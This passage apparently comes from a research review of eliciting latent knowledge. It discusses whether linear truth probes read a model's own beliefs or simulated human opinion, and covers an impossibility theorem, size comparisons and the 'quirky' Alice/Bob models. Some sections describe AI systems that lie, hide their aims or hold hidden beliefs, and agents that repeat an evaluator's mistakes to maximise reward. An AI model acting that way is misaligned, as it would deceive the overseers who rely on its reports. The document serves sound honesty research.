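ARC later offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new strategies. It evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of those people a total of $70,000. It also published several other approaches, along with counterexamples that it expected to break them.

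### When the reporter is a linear probe

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) extends the ELK approach to language models, where a truth probe can serve as the reporter. A linear probe computes only one weighted sum, so it cannot interpret a video or work out what a person would conclude. It therefore cannot be a human simulator that does its own reasoning.

A linear probe can still read a simulation of human opinion that the model has already computed. Representing what people would say helps a language model predict human writing, so training may produce such a representation. If the model represents human opinion along a line, the probe only needs the right weights to read it. Reading human opinion is then as simple as reading the model's belief, so a preference for simple probes cannot decide between them. The result depends on which features the model represents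 linearly, as the table shows for a probe trained on questions that people can answer.

| Is the model's belief linear? | Is human opinion linear? | What the probe probably reads |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model's belief |
| Yes | Yes | Either, or a mixture |
| No | Yes | Human opinion |
| No | No | Something else that matches the labels, if anything does |

The vault argument suggests that models could move from the second row to the third as they improve. If a model's understanding of chemistry no longer used the concepts of chemistry textbooks, its activations might encode whether a textbook sentence is true in a way that no weighted sum can capture. The model would still need to predict what chemists write, so a weighted sum could still capture whether a chemist would accept the sentence.

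Researchers would have trouble noticing the change. The probe would remain accurate on questions with known answers, and might become more accurate, because a more capable model is also better at predicting what informed people think. On open questions, the probe would give the chemists' best guess, presented as the model's own view.

Better models would reduce one kind of ambiguity. It is easier to tell their beliefs from popular error, as long as some people know the right answers. In the earlier example with 40 misconceptions, a model that shares 10 of them disagrees with public opinion on 30, and a model that shares none disagrees on all 40. It is harder to tell a model's belief from the best judgement that people can offer.

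### An impossibility theorem

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) expressed part of the vault argument mathematically. They describe the world as a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and reward. A variable is latent for anyone who does not observe it directly. Neptune's position was latent for astronomers until Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846.

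An AI system can know more than its developers because it observes more, as Galle did, or because it draws better conclusions from the same observations. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the second case with a drone that streams all its laser distance measurements to a person who cannot interpret them.

In Friedl and colleagues' framework, a question asks for the value of one variable. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value, and honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. A football referee who believes a linesman's mistaken signal makes an honest call that is not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that truthful and honest answers are the same for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer. Rewarding such an agent for truthful answers would amount to rewarding it for honest ones.

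When developers cannot observe a variable, they can reward answers about it only for matching an evaluator's best guess, not for being true. An agent that always gives that guess is called an evaluation simulator, or a human simulator if the evaluator is a person.

According to one theorem, every agent that performs optimally in training must give the evaluator's answer on questions where the evaluator's mistakes are predictable. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that humans have more than five senses, but 80 per cent sure that the evaluator will mark "five" as correct. If an answer earns 1 point for matching the evaluator's and 0 otherwise, "five" earns 0.8 on average and the honest answer earns 0.2.

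Random mistakes need not have this effect. If the evaluator knows the right answer but reports the wrong one 10 per cent of the time, the honest answer matches with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and it remains the better choice.

The main theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an engineer who labels computer code as correct or incorrect. The engineer labels all the training code correctly, but other code contains bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. The proof compares two goals, "give the correct answer" and "match the engineer". Both reward the same behaviour in training, so an agent that pursues the second performs perfectly there but repeats the engineer's mistakes on the subtle bugs. If the training method does not favour any one of the agents that perform optimally in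 training, it may produce this one.

The theorem assumes that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so it leaves out ontology identification, the problem of translating between the agent's concepts and people's. Friedl and colleagues also assume that each question refers unambiguously to one of these variables, and that the agent is never wrong about what it observes. The result suggests that getting honest reports is a problem even when translation is trivial, and removing the shared variables would hardly make it easier.

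The indifference condition limits the result more. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The theorem gives no probability that such a method will produce the evaluation simulator, and it does not apply to a method that developers know to favour honest agents. The penalties on complexity and computing time are attempts to find a method that does favour them. The paper's abstract says more broadly that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty, but the formal version needs the indifference condition.

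The theorem is about agents trained to answer questions, whereas training a probe doesn't change the model. A probe trained on human labels still resembles these agents, because its loss compares its output with an evaluator's verdict. But a probe can only be a weighted sum of one model's activations, and that restriction might exclude the evaluation simulator or the honest reporter, depending on the model. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution of their own, but list feedback from methods for examining models' internals as a direction for future work.

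### Will truth stay simple?

Burns agreed that CCS might find what people would say instead of what a model takes to be true. He guessed that the models of his time represented only what people would say. If he was right, experiments on them could not show whether a probe can pick out a model's own belief, because those models had none.

He was more hopeful about later models. Language models represent sentiment in a simple, roughly linear way because it helps them predict text, and he expected them to represent truth similarly, even for statements that people cannot judge. For instance, a model trained to predict news articles from their dates might learn to forecast events, and an accurate picture of the world is more useful for forecasting than a record of what people believe.

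His hypothesis was that either future models will represent the truth of such statements, much as current models represent features that match the truth of ordinary ones, or a suitable prompt or a small change in training will make them do so. He put the probability at about 75 to 80 per cent, with most of that coming from the second possibility.

In his reply to Burns, Christiano agreed that if truth is linear, answering honestly is much simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in the ELK report, and extracting a model's beliefs would be relatively easy. He thought this had little to do with labels, because methods with and without labels both depend on truth being simple to read.

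Christiano was less sure that truth would be simple to read out for facts people do not know. Burns's argument shows that tracking truth is useful to a model, but not that reading it out is simpler than using everything the model knows to produce the answer with the lowest loss. Christiano still thought the hypothesis had better than even odds, at least for some time after models pass human level. Burns guessed that Christiano's figure was about 60 per cent, so their disagreement was fairly small. Christiano added that it would seem "kind of crazy" to him if every approach failed, and that he focused on worlds where that happens as a choice of research method.

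Burns asked what makes truth different from sentiment. One possible answer is that people write about feelings constantly, so the training text is full of cues about which passages are positive. No text records the right answers to questions nobody has solved. A model can learn to track truth on such questions only indirectly, for example from the results of experiments or from later events. The strength of this indirect pressure probably matters more than how well linear probes do on facts about cities.

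A reader also objected that a model might represent only what the most accurate writers would say. Burns thought this was likely by default in many settings. But he expected the truth to improve predictions in at least some other settings, and suspected that this would be enough for the model to represent it.

Christiano worried most about knowledge that a model does not connect to language. Burns's example was MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games at a superhuman level but cannot express what it has learned in words. A language model could have similar knowledge, for example about how proteins fold, and not use it when it reads a sentence about a protein. A probe would still return a score for that sentence, but the activations would not contain the model's best answer.

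## What do comparisons across model sizes show?

Researchers cannot test a probe on questions that nobody can answer, but they can run the same test on small and large models and look for a trend. Trends in readability and stability are easy to confuse. Readability is how accurately a probe separates true statements from false ones in the kind of text it was trained on. Stability is how little its readings change when the conversation, role or style around a statement changes. As models grow, a truth-like feature could become more readable but less stable, with its value depending more on who is speaking.

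Few studies measure truth probes at several model sizes, so the table below also covers some related work. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) picks truthful answers using model components called value vectors, with no trained probe. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trains linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) does the same for answers from models told to be honest or to lie. Two other studies probe for things unrelated to belief. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probes for which items a text has paired together, and *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) probes for which of the "Big Five" personality traits a questionnaire item concerns.

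Sizes count a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so 7B means 7 billion. Results run from the smallest model to the largest.

| Study | Models | Measure | Result | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2 7B, 13B, 70B | Truth probe's accuracy on new topics | Better in the larger models | Same family, but the 70B model stores the information less predictably |
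| *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* | Gemma-2 2B, 9B; Llama-2 7B, 13B | Accuracy at picking truthful answers | 70.3, 78.4; 66.0, 70.2 per cent | Same family in each pair, but larger models know more answers |
| Boxo and colleagues | Llama and Qwen, 1.5B to 14B | Accuracy on deceptive arguments | Chance at 1.5B, 70 to 80 per cent above 7B | Families |
| *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* | Pythia, 160M upwards | Accuracy on pairings in a text | Near chance at 160M and 410M, 0.65 to 0.71 from 1B | Same family |
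| *Psychological Concept Neurons* | Several families, 2B to 8B | Accuracy on personality traits | Much the same at each size | Little, since it compares sizes within a family |
| Kumar | Gemma 3 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Deception probe's AUROC on ordinary answers | 0.999, 0.998, 0.999, 1.000 | Same family, different layers |
| Kumar | As above | The same probe's AUROC on answers in unusual styles | 0.65, 0.76, 0.61, 0.49 | Same family, different layers |
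| Ying and colleagues | Llama 8B, 70B | Truth probe's AUROC on sycophantic answers | 0.59, 0.62 | Chat training may differ |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B, 12B, 27B | Change in truth readings over a conversation | Little change, reversal, stronger reversal | Same family, but the 4B model handles context less well |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | Qwen 3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | Shift of a character's mistakes towards "true" after Open Character Training | 0.09, 0.20 with new probes; 0.05, 0.04 with the original ones | Family, training and layer |

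### Truth often becomes easier to read

Marks and Tegmark provide the most direct evidence. They plotted each model's activations along the two directions of greatest variation, which they found without using truth labels. In the 7B model, number comparisons grouped by surface features, such as whether the statement contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". A feature that represented only whether the first number is bigger would produce this pattern. In the 70B model, true statements separated from false ones in the same direction for both kinds of comparison.

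Marks and Tegmark conclude that small models represent surface features of a sentence and larger ones represent more abstract properties, possibly including truth. This would explain why probes transfer better in larger models. Part of the rise in value-vector scores from 70.3 to 78.4 per cent could come from Gemma-2 9B having learned more facts. Differences in knowledge are a less likely explanation for Marks and Tegmark's result, because they chose statements that the models very probably understood.

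Their interventions, in which an effect of 1 is a complete switch between "true" and "false", give less consistent results. With a logistic regression direction from statements about cities, the effect of pushing false statements towards "true" rose from 0.13 in the 13B model to 0.55 in the 70B model, and the effect of pushing true statements towards "false" rose from 0.19 to 0.99. With the difference between the averages for true and false statements as the direction, the first effect fell from 0.77 to 0.58 and the second barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.89. The 13B model evidently already used a similar direction, and logistic regression was worse at finding it in that model, so some of the apparent gain with size comes from the method used to find the direction.

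Readability doesn't always rise steadily with model size. The Pythia results look like a threshold, with little improvement above 1B. In the OLMo-2 family, the 13B model ended lower than the 1B model, at 1.58 times chance compared with 2.33, although the paper treats these figures as descriptive because the code behind them is missing.

Kumar's probes were almost perfect even at 1B, while Boxo and colleagues found no probe that beat chance at 1.5B. One likely reason is that Kumar's honest and deceptive answers came from different system prompts, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction to lie. Between 29 and 41 per cent of the supposedly deceptive answers were in fact correct. The probe detected these as easily as real lies, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 in the 4B model and 0.998 and 1.000 in the 27B model. Probes can apparently detect an instruction to lie easily at every size,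 but that is little evidence of whether they can detect truth as easily.

Boxo and colleagues also counted the directions that encode deception by removing each one and searching for another. They found about 20 in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in Qwen 14B, but also nearly 100 in a DeepSeek model of only 7B. These counts don't necessarily mean that larger models have more kinds of deception or belief, for the reason Burns gave about truth probes.

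### Stability does not follow the same trend

Lampinen and colleagues replayed their conversations about consciousness and chakras to the smaller Gemma 3 models. The probe's readings on the topic under discussion reversed in the 12B model, though somewhat less strongly than in the 27B model, and showed little reliable change in the 4B model. If this is an effect of size, conversations can more easily reverse the truth readings of larger models. The researchers relate this to earlier findings that larger models generally adapt more readily to their context, which makes them better at learning from examples in a prompt and easier to manipulate with long prompts.

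They could not separate the effect of size from the 4B model's weaker grasp of context. A model that loses track of a conversation cannot represent the speaker's position, so its probe readings may be stable only because it has understood less. A small model may also separate right from wrong answers so poorly at the start that there is little separation to reverse. This problem ruled out Qwen3 14B for the longer conversations.

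Lampinen and colleagues report answer accuracy before and after the conversations only for the 27B model, which makes the 4B result harder to interpret. If the 4B model's answers changed while its probe readings did not, the two models would differ in how they represent a role. If its answers also stayed the same, the conversations may have had little effect on it.

Kumar found the sharpest apparent loss of stability. Kumar trained probes on plain answers and tested them on answers in eight styles, including those of a pirate and a sarcastic speaker. Average AUROC rose from 0.65 at 1B to 0.76 at 4B, then fell to 0.49 at 27B, which is no better than guessing. Kumar attributes the fall to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which erases the cues the probe had learned. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised AUROC on the other four to 0.979 at 4B and 0.983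 at 27B, and Kumar concludes that the decline with size came entirely from narrow training data.

The choice of layer seems to matter more. The first experiment read layer 27 of the 27B model, and the second read layer 34. At layer 34, the probe trained without any added styles averaged about 0.92 across the eight styles, compared with 0.91 for the 4B model. On the four styles held back for testing, the extra training data improved the 27B result only from 0.92 to 0.98. So reading a different layer mostly removes the collapse at 27B and leaves almost no difference between the two sizes.

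Comparing truth probes at one layer per model could make an early stage of processing look like a small model's limitation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that at layer 7, about 0.1 of the truth-related variation in activations lay along the general truth direction and about 0.38 along the polarity-sensitive one, which reverses when a sentence contains "not". A probe there would mostly pick up the polarity-sensitive direction. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar progression across the layers of the 13B model. The direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the one for their negations in early layers, at right angles to it further on, and finally the same.

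The choice of token position can cause the same problem. In the 7B and 13B models, the punctuation after a statement carries information about the whole statement. In the 70B model, it does so for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish translations.

### Differences between families

The effect of size is even harder to isolate when the models come from different families. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) tests several families because earlier research found that models of similar size behaved differently depending on their architecture and training. Sturgeon and colleagues compared Qwen 3 8B with Llama 3.3 70B, so any difference they found could be due to the developers' training as easily as to the number of parameters.

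Their figures also depend on the probe. The first table shows that after Open Character Training, Llama's shift was about twice Qwen's with retrained probes but slightly smaller than Qwen's with the original ones. With the original direction but a reset scale, Llama's shift was about five times Qwen's, at 0.39 against 0.08.

For emergent misalignment the researchers had a third model, Qwen 2.5 14B. The table shows how far denials of historical atrocities moved towards "true".

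| Probe | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on each altered model | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Original probe and scale | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

Neither row rises steadily with size. The 14B model, which other researchers had trained, also gave harmful answers more often than the other two models. Sturgeon and colleagues found larger shifts in more strongly misaligned versions of Llama.

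The nearest thing to a controlled comparison is between Qwen 3 8B and Llama, which were trained on the same number of examples with the same recipe. Training on bad medical advice shifted statements about atrocities further in Llama. The shift was 0.18 in Llama and 0.03 in Qwen after 4,000 examples, and 0.44 and 0.29 after 7,049. Character training gave no consistent pattern. As the number of examples increased, Llama's shift went from −0.03 to 0.17 and Qwen's went from 0.07 to −0.05. Llama's change of 0.20 is larger than the gap between the two models after Open Character Training, so that gap is weak evidence of an effect of size.

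Chat training also had a larger effect than size in Ying and colleagues' experiments on sycophantic answers. It lowered the probes' AUROC by at least 0.12 in both Llama models. After chat training, the two models' AUROCs differed by 0.03.

### Why a rising score does not identify the belief

Even if probes scored consistently higher on larger models, that would not show whose belief they read. Larger models know more facts and also predict human opinion better, and both improvements raise a probe's score on questions that people can answer.

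The earlier invented test, with 960 ordinary statements and 40 misconceptions, shows how this can happen. A small model is right about 768 of the ordinary statements and 10 of the misconceptions, and its predictions of human opinion happen to match the facts equally often. A large model is right about 950 ordinary statements and 36 misconceptions, but its predictions of human opinion match the facts on 950 and 2, because it has learned which mistakes people make. The table gives the accuracy of two probes that read these representations perfectly.

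| What the probe reads | Statements | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model belief | All 1,000 | 77.8% | 98.6% |
| Predicted human belief | All 1,000 | 77.8% | 95.2% |
| Model belief | 40 misconceptions | 25% | 90% |
| Predicted human belief | 40 misconceptions | 25% | 5% |

Both probes improve greatly with size over the whole test. Their accuracies move in opposite directions only on the misconceptions, and none of the size comparisons above reports a truth probe's accuracy on such statements separately. The statements used by Marks and Tegmark and by Sturgeon and colleagues can't show whether a probe tracks the facts or present-day opinion.

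These studies also don't compare how well models of different sizes distinguish their own view from someone else's. Zhu and colleagues probed separately for a character's beliefs and the facts of a story, but both of their models had about 7 billion parameters.

None of the studies compared here tests a 2026 frontier model. The largest model they test is Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024. Outside researchers need a model's weights to read its activations, and developers usually keep the weights of their strongest models private. Developers could run the same comparisons on their own models, including versions of different sizes with the same training data. If truth probes start to follow human opinion only once a model knows things that no person knows, the models tested so far may be too weak to show it.

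## How could the model's belief be told apart from the other candidates?

To tell whose belief a probe reads, researchers need tests that would give different results for different candidates. Burns suggested some such tests in December 2022, as part of a plan for making very capable models honest.

### Burns's plan: list the candidates, then choose

Burns and colleagues based CCS on the claim that few features other than truth are logically consistent. Burns extended this claim to a future model that knows more than people, and guessed that it would consistently represent only a few truth-like features. On a random question, it may help the model to work out whether an answer is true and whether a person would accept it. Working out whether Bill Gates would accept it rarely helps, unless the prompt asks about him.

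Burns also guessed that researchers could list these features by running something like CCS repeatedly, each time looking for a low-loss feature that is uncorrelated with those already found. If the list includes the model's own belief, they then only have to identify it.

Burns measured that last step in bits. Choosing among n candidates takes log₂ n bits, because each bit answers a yes-or-no question that halves the list. That is 1 bit for 2 candidates, 3 bits for 8, and 10 bits for 1,024. He expected one to three bits to remain and thought ten would not be very different. By comparison, a linear probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 weights to set.

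A question can help identify the model's belief only if the candidates disagree about it, and candidates that mostly agree are also hard to find separately. In the earlier invented test, a model that shares 10 of the public's 40 misconceptions agrees with the public on 970 of 1,000 statements, a correlation of about 0.94. If a search had already found the model's belief and then looked for a second, uncorrelated feature, it would miss public opinion, or vice versa. A search can also return too many probes. Roger found 20 probes at right angles to one another that gave mostly the same answers.

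### How many truth-like features are there?

Farquhar and colleagues reject the idea that the list of truth-like features would be short, because they expect models to represent the beliefs of many groups and individuals. In a critique of CCS published the same month as Burns's plan, Huben argued that a model that can convincingly play many characters could have hundreds of truth-like features, such as one for what a very capable anarcho-syndicalist would believe, and that these would disagree in complicated, overlapping ways. He accepted that the model's own knowledge might have a stronger signal than the rest, but wanted to see an experiment.

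Burns's arithmetic still works with hundreds of candidates, since picking out one of 300 takes at most 9 bits. Huben's other objection, that CCS was wrong 29 per cent of the time, is more serious. A yes-or-no check with random errors at that rate supplies only about 0.13 bits, so getting 10 bits would take nearly 80 checks instead of 10.

Burns and his critics may also have been counting different kinds of features. Burns meant features that a model computes on nearly every question, while a feature for Republican opinion could be useful even if the model computed it only for political text. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* supports Burns, calling it implausible in its appendix that a model keeps a readable record of Jennifer Aniston's knowledge in most contexts. But if models compute such features only in some contexts, a list of candidates drawn up from neutral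 questions would leave out any character that a later conversation introduces, and a probe can track what such a character believes.

One commenter on Burns's plan argued that the number of candidates could be far larger. Suppose a model gives each fact its own number in the activation, which is +1 if the text asserts the fact and −1 if the text denies it. Any probe with weights of +1 or −1 on these numbers gives a fact and its denial opposite scores, so it passes the consistency test. With 3 facts there are 8 such probes, and with 300 facts there are 2³⁰⁰. Picking one of the 2³⁰⁰ takes 300 bits of information, as much as labelling every fact true or false.

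The commenter thought this exact encoding unlikely, but expected real models to use something similar for groups of facts, such as claims that Democrats accept and Republicans reject. Thirty groups would give about a billion candidates, and picking out one would take 30 bits. Another reader objected that the number of features in a model cannot grow exponentially with the size of its activations. That limit applies to the features a model stores, but CCS looks for any direction with a low loss, and 30 stored features can combine into a billion such directions.

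The same commenter suggested a way to avoid choosing between the candidates. To check whether a plan is dangerous, researchers could search for any consistent probe that rates it differently from plans known to be safe, and reject the plan if they find one. If the model's belief is among the candidates, this catches every plan that the model takes to be dangerous. It also rejects plans that only a mistaken candidate flags. If 100 candidates each flagged a random 2 per cent of safe plans, the check would reject 87 per cent of safe plans. The commenter would exclude uninteresting candidates by how simple or prominent they are, but that brings back part of the problem of choosing between candidates.

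### Questions that no human can answer

Burns proposed a test for when only two candidates remain, the model's belief and what a human would say. The test uses questions that only the model can answer. A probe that reads human opinion should score these near 0.5, because people do not know the answers, while a probe that reads the model's belief should score them near 0 or 1.

A commenter objected that a simulated human could be confidently wrong, because people do not answer "I don't know" when they think they have all the relevant information but have missed something subtle or fallen for a trick. Burns replied that researchers choose the questions, so they can pick ones on which people have no real opinion. The commenter agreed that this might work.

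A confident score is still weak evidence of belief. CCS trains a probe to give confident scores whatever feature it reads, and multiplying a probe's weights and bias by 10 turns a score of 0.6 into 0.98. Canavan and colleagues warn that label-free methods may give confident predictions on tasks beyond a model's abilities, and their own methods were also confident about political value claims. The test needs a control, such as the results of coin tosses that the model has no information about. A probe that reads the model's belief should be confident on the hard questions and uncertain about the coin tosses.

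The test also fails if the simulated human is too capable. A model could represent what an excellent chemist would conclude after years of further work, perhaps with as much confidence as its own view. The commenter also suggested that a deceptive model might produce only the activations that fit a human's beliefs, in which case both candidates would look uncertain.

### A speaker that lies

The candidates might also include what a misaligned AI system that hides its aims would say. Such a system could be as confident as the model on hard questions. Burns suggested that deliberate lying leaves a trace. Suppose researchers know that one of two features, A and B, is the model's belief and the other is what a simulated liar says, but not which is which. The two disagree exactly where the liar lies. If it lies on purpose, the simulation should include some record of when it is lying, which an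 honest view doesn't need.

The researchers would then train one probe to predict the disagreements from A's representations and another to predict them from B's. If the AUROC is 0.6 for A's probe and 0.9 for B's, B is probably the liar.

Burns offered this as a rough sketch, and it has gaps. Both features are directions in the same activations, so it is unclear which representations "belong" to each, though prompting the model to speak in each role might separate them. The comparison could also fail if the liar is dishonest about only one subject, such as its own plans, because a probe could then predict the lies from the subject of the question, using either set of representations. The test does not help with predicted human belief, because a simulated person who is sincerely mistaken has no record of lying. Cooney found that detectors did much worse on models trained to hold a hidden belief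 than on models told to lie, which suggests that the record of lying may be faint in models with hidden beliefs, where detecting it matters most.

Another reader proposed comparing how often each candidate breaks the rules of logic. If a probe rates "P" and "if P then Q" as true, it should also rate "Q" as true. A very capable model should contradict itself less often than the people it simulates, and it has little reason to use computation to make a view it does not hold consistent. But probe errors could easily hide the difference, because a probe that is wrong 5 per cent of the time at random makes at least one mistake in about 14 per cent of such sets of three statements.

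### Models with a planted error

All these tests need a model that knows more than people, or at least a good list of candidates. An easier experiment is to train a model to give a false answer and check whether a probe still finds the true one. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues took eight open models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters and trained a separate copy of each on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave them 96 models.

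The model learns to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to follow a wrong rule when it names Bob.

| Question | When Bob says yes |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | The result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | The city lies east of the Greenwich meridian |
| Is this review positive? | The review contains any of 2,000 positive words |
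| Did this person write this book? | The author's first name is right |

Bob accepts 34 + 25 = 69 and rejects 34 + 25 = 59. A probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn to read either the correct answer or what the model is about to say, because the two are the same there. They differ in Bob's prompts, and the researchers know both answers to every question, so they can tell which one the probe follows.

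Mallen and colleagues compared seven linear methods. Three use the activation at the end of the question: logistic regression, the difference between the average activations for true and false examples, and linear discriminant analysis, which also accounts for how activations vary within each group. The other four use contrast pairs. The researchers trained a probe on each layer and chose the earliest layer whose probe achieved at least 95 per cent of the best layer's gain over chance. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.88.

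They report the share of the performance gap that a probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a last-layer probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of a last-layer probe trained on Bob's answers in his own prompts. In the hardest experiment, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe's AUROC was 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87.

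| Method | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of averages | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference of averages on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| Top principal component | 66% | 54% |

Probes trained only on Alice's prompts still mostly read the correct answer when the model was giving Bob's answers. Probes trained on Bob's wrong answers did not simply switch to the model's output in Alice's prompts. The models apparently represented both views whichever name was in the prompt, much as Joshi and colleagues' small arithmetic model did for its simulated speakers.

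The averages combine widely varying results. On hard questions, the best method recovered 92 per cent of the gap for hemispheres and for reviews, but only 40 per cent for science questions. For state capitals and authors, further training barely taught the models Bob's errors, so the floor and ceiling are almost equal and the percentage means little.

Probes on middle layers generally followed the correct answer, but some on later layers followed whatever answer the model was about to output, so a researcher who chose a late layer could conclude that the model believes Bob. The share recovered on hard questions rose with the capability of the underlying model, which is mildly encouraging, although the largest model had only 12 billion parameters.

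CCS and the top principal component rarely switched to the model's output, and their accuracy on Alice's prompts predicted their accuracy on Bob's well, which would help someone who cannot check Bob's answers. But they were less accurate to begin with, and got worse when trained on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. CCS then recovered 15 per cent of the gap and the top principal component 36 per cent. Varied wording also hurt them. On Mistral 7B, CCS fell from 67 per cent to about zero when at least ten prompt templates were used instead of one, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87 to 83 per cent.

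Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag Bob's answers without working out the right ones. They recorded the probe scores at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far a new question's scores were from that pattern. The best version separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. The method could warn people not to trust an answer, but it does not identify a belief, and the name "Bob" may itself make the activations unusual.

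### Why a planted error may be easier to see through

To apply Bob's rule for sums, a model has to work out the true sum and then change its first digit, so the correct answer almost certainly appears somewhere in the middle layers. Five of the 12 sets of questions are arithmetic with a rule of this kind. A model can pick up a misconception from ordinary text without working out a better answer, for example by learning that "five" follows "the number of human senses is".

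The researchers also kept the further training light by using LoRA, a method that makes small changes to a model's weights. When they changed all the weights instead, the best method's share on hard questions fell from 76 to 69 per cent on the models compared. They suspect that even the light training overwrote some of the models' natural mechanisms, and that the new representations had little other knowledge to compete with for space. Half of the training also rewarded the correct answers, which kept them in use.

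Mallen and colleagues describe a more worrying case that they did not test, in which a model always uses a method that does not track truth but fails only on questions people cannot check. There are no Alice prompts on which such a model uses a better method, so a probe trained on its checkable answers might learn the faulty one. Mallen and colleagues suggest building models whose errors come from ordinary human feedback, with no name in the prompt to show when a label is unreliable.

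The experiment with quirky models also cannot separate the model's belief from informed human opinion, because Alice's correct answers are also what a well-informed person would say. It is still good evidence that probes don't merely read the model's next answer.

In *MechELK*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) report better results than CCS on quirky models with a method that finds internal features, checks whether they affect the answer and then amplifies them. As they describe it, the method selects features that raise the probability of the correct answer, so it needs that answer in advance. Its score is therefore little evidence of how well it would work on questions whose answers nobody knows. Park and colleagues also wrongly credit Mallen and colleagues with inventing CCS, which is another reason for caution. Cooney's models with hidden beliefs and Slocum and colleagues' implanted facts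 are more informative follow-ups to the Alice and Bob experiments, and standard probes often failed on both.

### Other tests and what their results would favour

The table sets out four further kinds of test, with the result that would favour each candidate.

| Test | Model belief | Predicted human belief | Persona belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims on which the candidates disagree | Scores follow the view that the model acts on | Scores follow the popular view | Scores follow the character's view |
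| A probe trained across many characters and tested on a new one | Scores stay put, and side with the model against the public | Scores stay put, and side with the public | Scores change with the character |
| Changing the feature during a practical task | The model's calculations and plans change | Only its predictions of what people will say change | Only what it says in character changes |
| Questions settled later | The probe beats the best human forecasts | The probe matches human forecasts | The probe matches the character's forecasts |

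The easiest test is to use claims on which the candidates disagree, and even a few can provide strong evidence. Suppose a probe reads its feature correctly 70 per cent of the time and researchers have 30 claims on which the model and the public disagree. If the probe agrees with the model on 21 and the public on 9, and its errors are independent, that result is (0.7 / 0.3)¹², or about 26,000, times more likely if the probe reads the model's belief than if it reads the public's.

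The 30 claims are hard to find, since the model may share the public's mistakes. Researchers could ask the model what is true and what most people think, keep the questions on which its two answers differ, and check that it uses the answer it called true in calculations. This method is reasonable when the model has no incentive to lie. Claims on which a model disagrees with the best experts are much harder to find, since a model that is wrong about a fact will often be wrong about what experts say too.

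Training a probe on many characters can stop it from relying on features that follow the speaker. Suppose there are 20 characters, each wrong about a different 30 per cent of the questions. A probe that reads the current character's view would match the facts only 70 per cent of the time, so training on factual labels should steer the probe away from that view. Lampinen and colleagues trained a probe to ignore "opposite day", but its output still reversed in longer conversations, so the test should use kinds of role-play that were absent from the training. Even a perfect result wouldn't show whether the probe reads public opinion or the model's belief, because people wrote the labels.

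Mallen and colleagues propose a related experiment that varies the number of characters in a model's training and how often each appears. This would show how many separate views the activations can represent. If probes can recover the views of only a few absent characters, Burns's short list of candidates becomes more plausible.

Changing a feature is informative only if the candidate beliefs would affect the task differently. Suppose a model believes a new alloy melts at 900°C, while engineers wrongly think it melts at 1,100°C. Researchers could weaken the feature that the probe reads, then ask the model to design a furnace and to predict an engineer's answer in an interview. If only the furnace design changes, the probe probably reads the model's belief. If only the predicted answer changes, it probably reads the model's prediction of human belief. If both change, the feature may contribute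 to both beliefs, for example because the model works out other people's views by adjusting its own.

Mallen and colleagues reflected quirky models' activations across the average activation along the probe's direction, so an activation 2 units above the average moved to 2 units below it. Using the difference between the average activations for true and false statements as the direction changed the models' answers much more than using directions from logistic regression or linear discriminant analysis. In early layers, every method reduced the answers to chance, probably because the reflected activations were unlike any that the model normally produces. Such experiments therefore need a control that moves the activations just as far in a random direction. Mallen and colleagues also suggest changing Alice's representation while the prompt names Bob. If Bob's answers change, the model may be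 producing them by altering the true answer.

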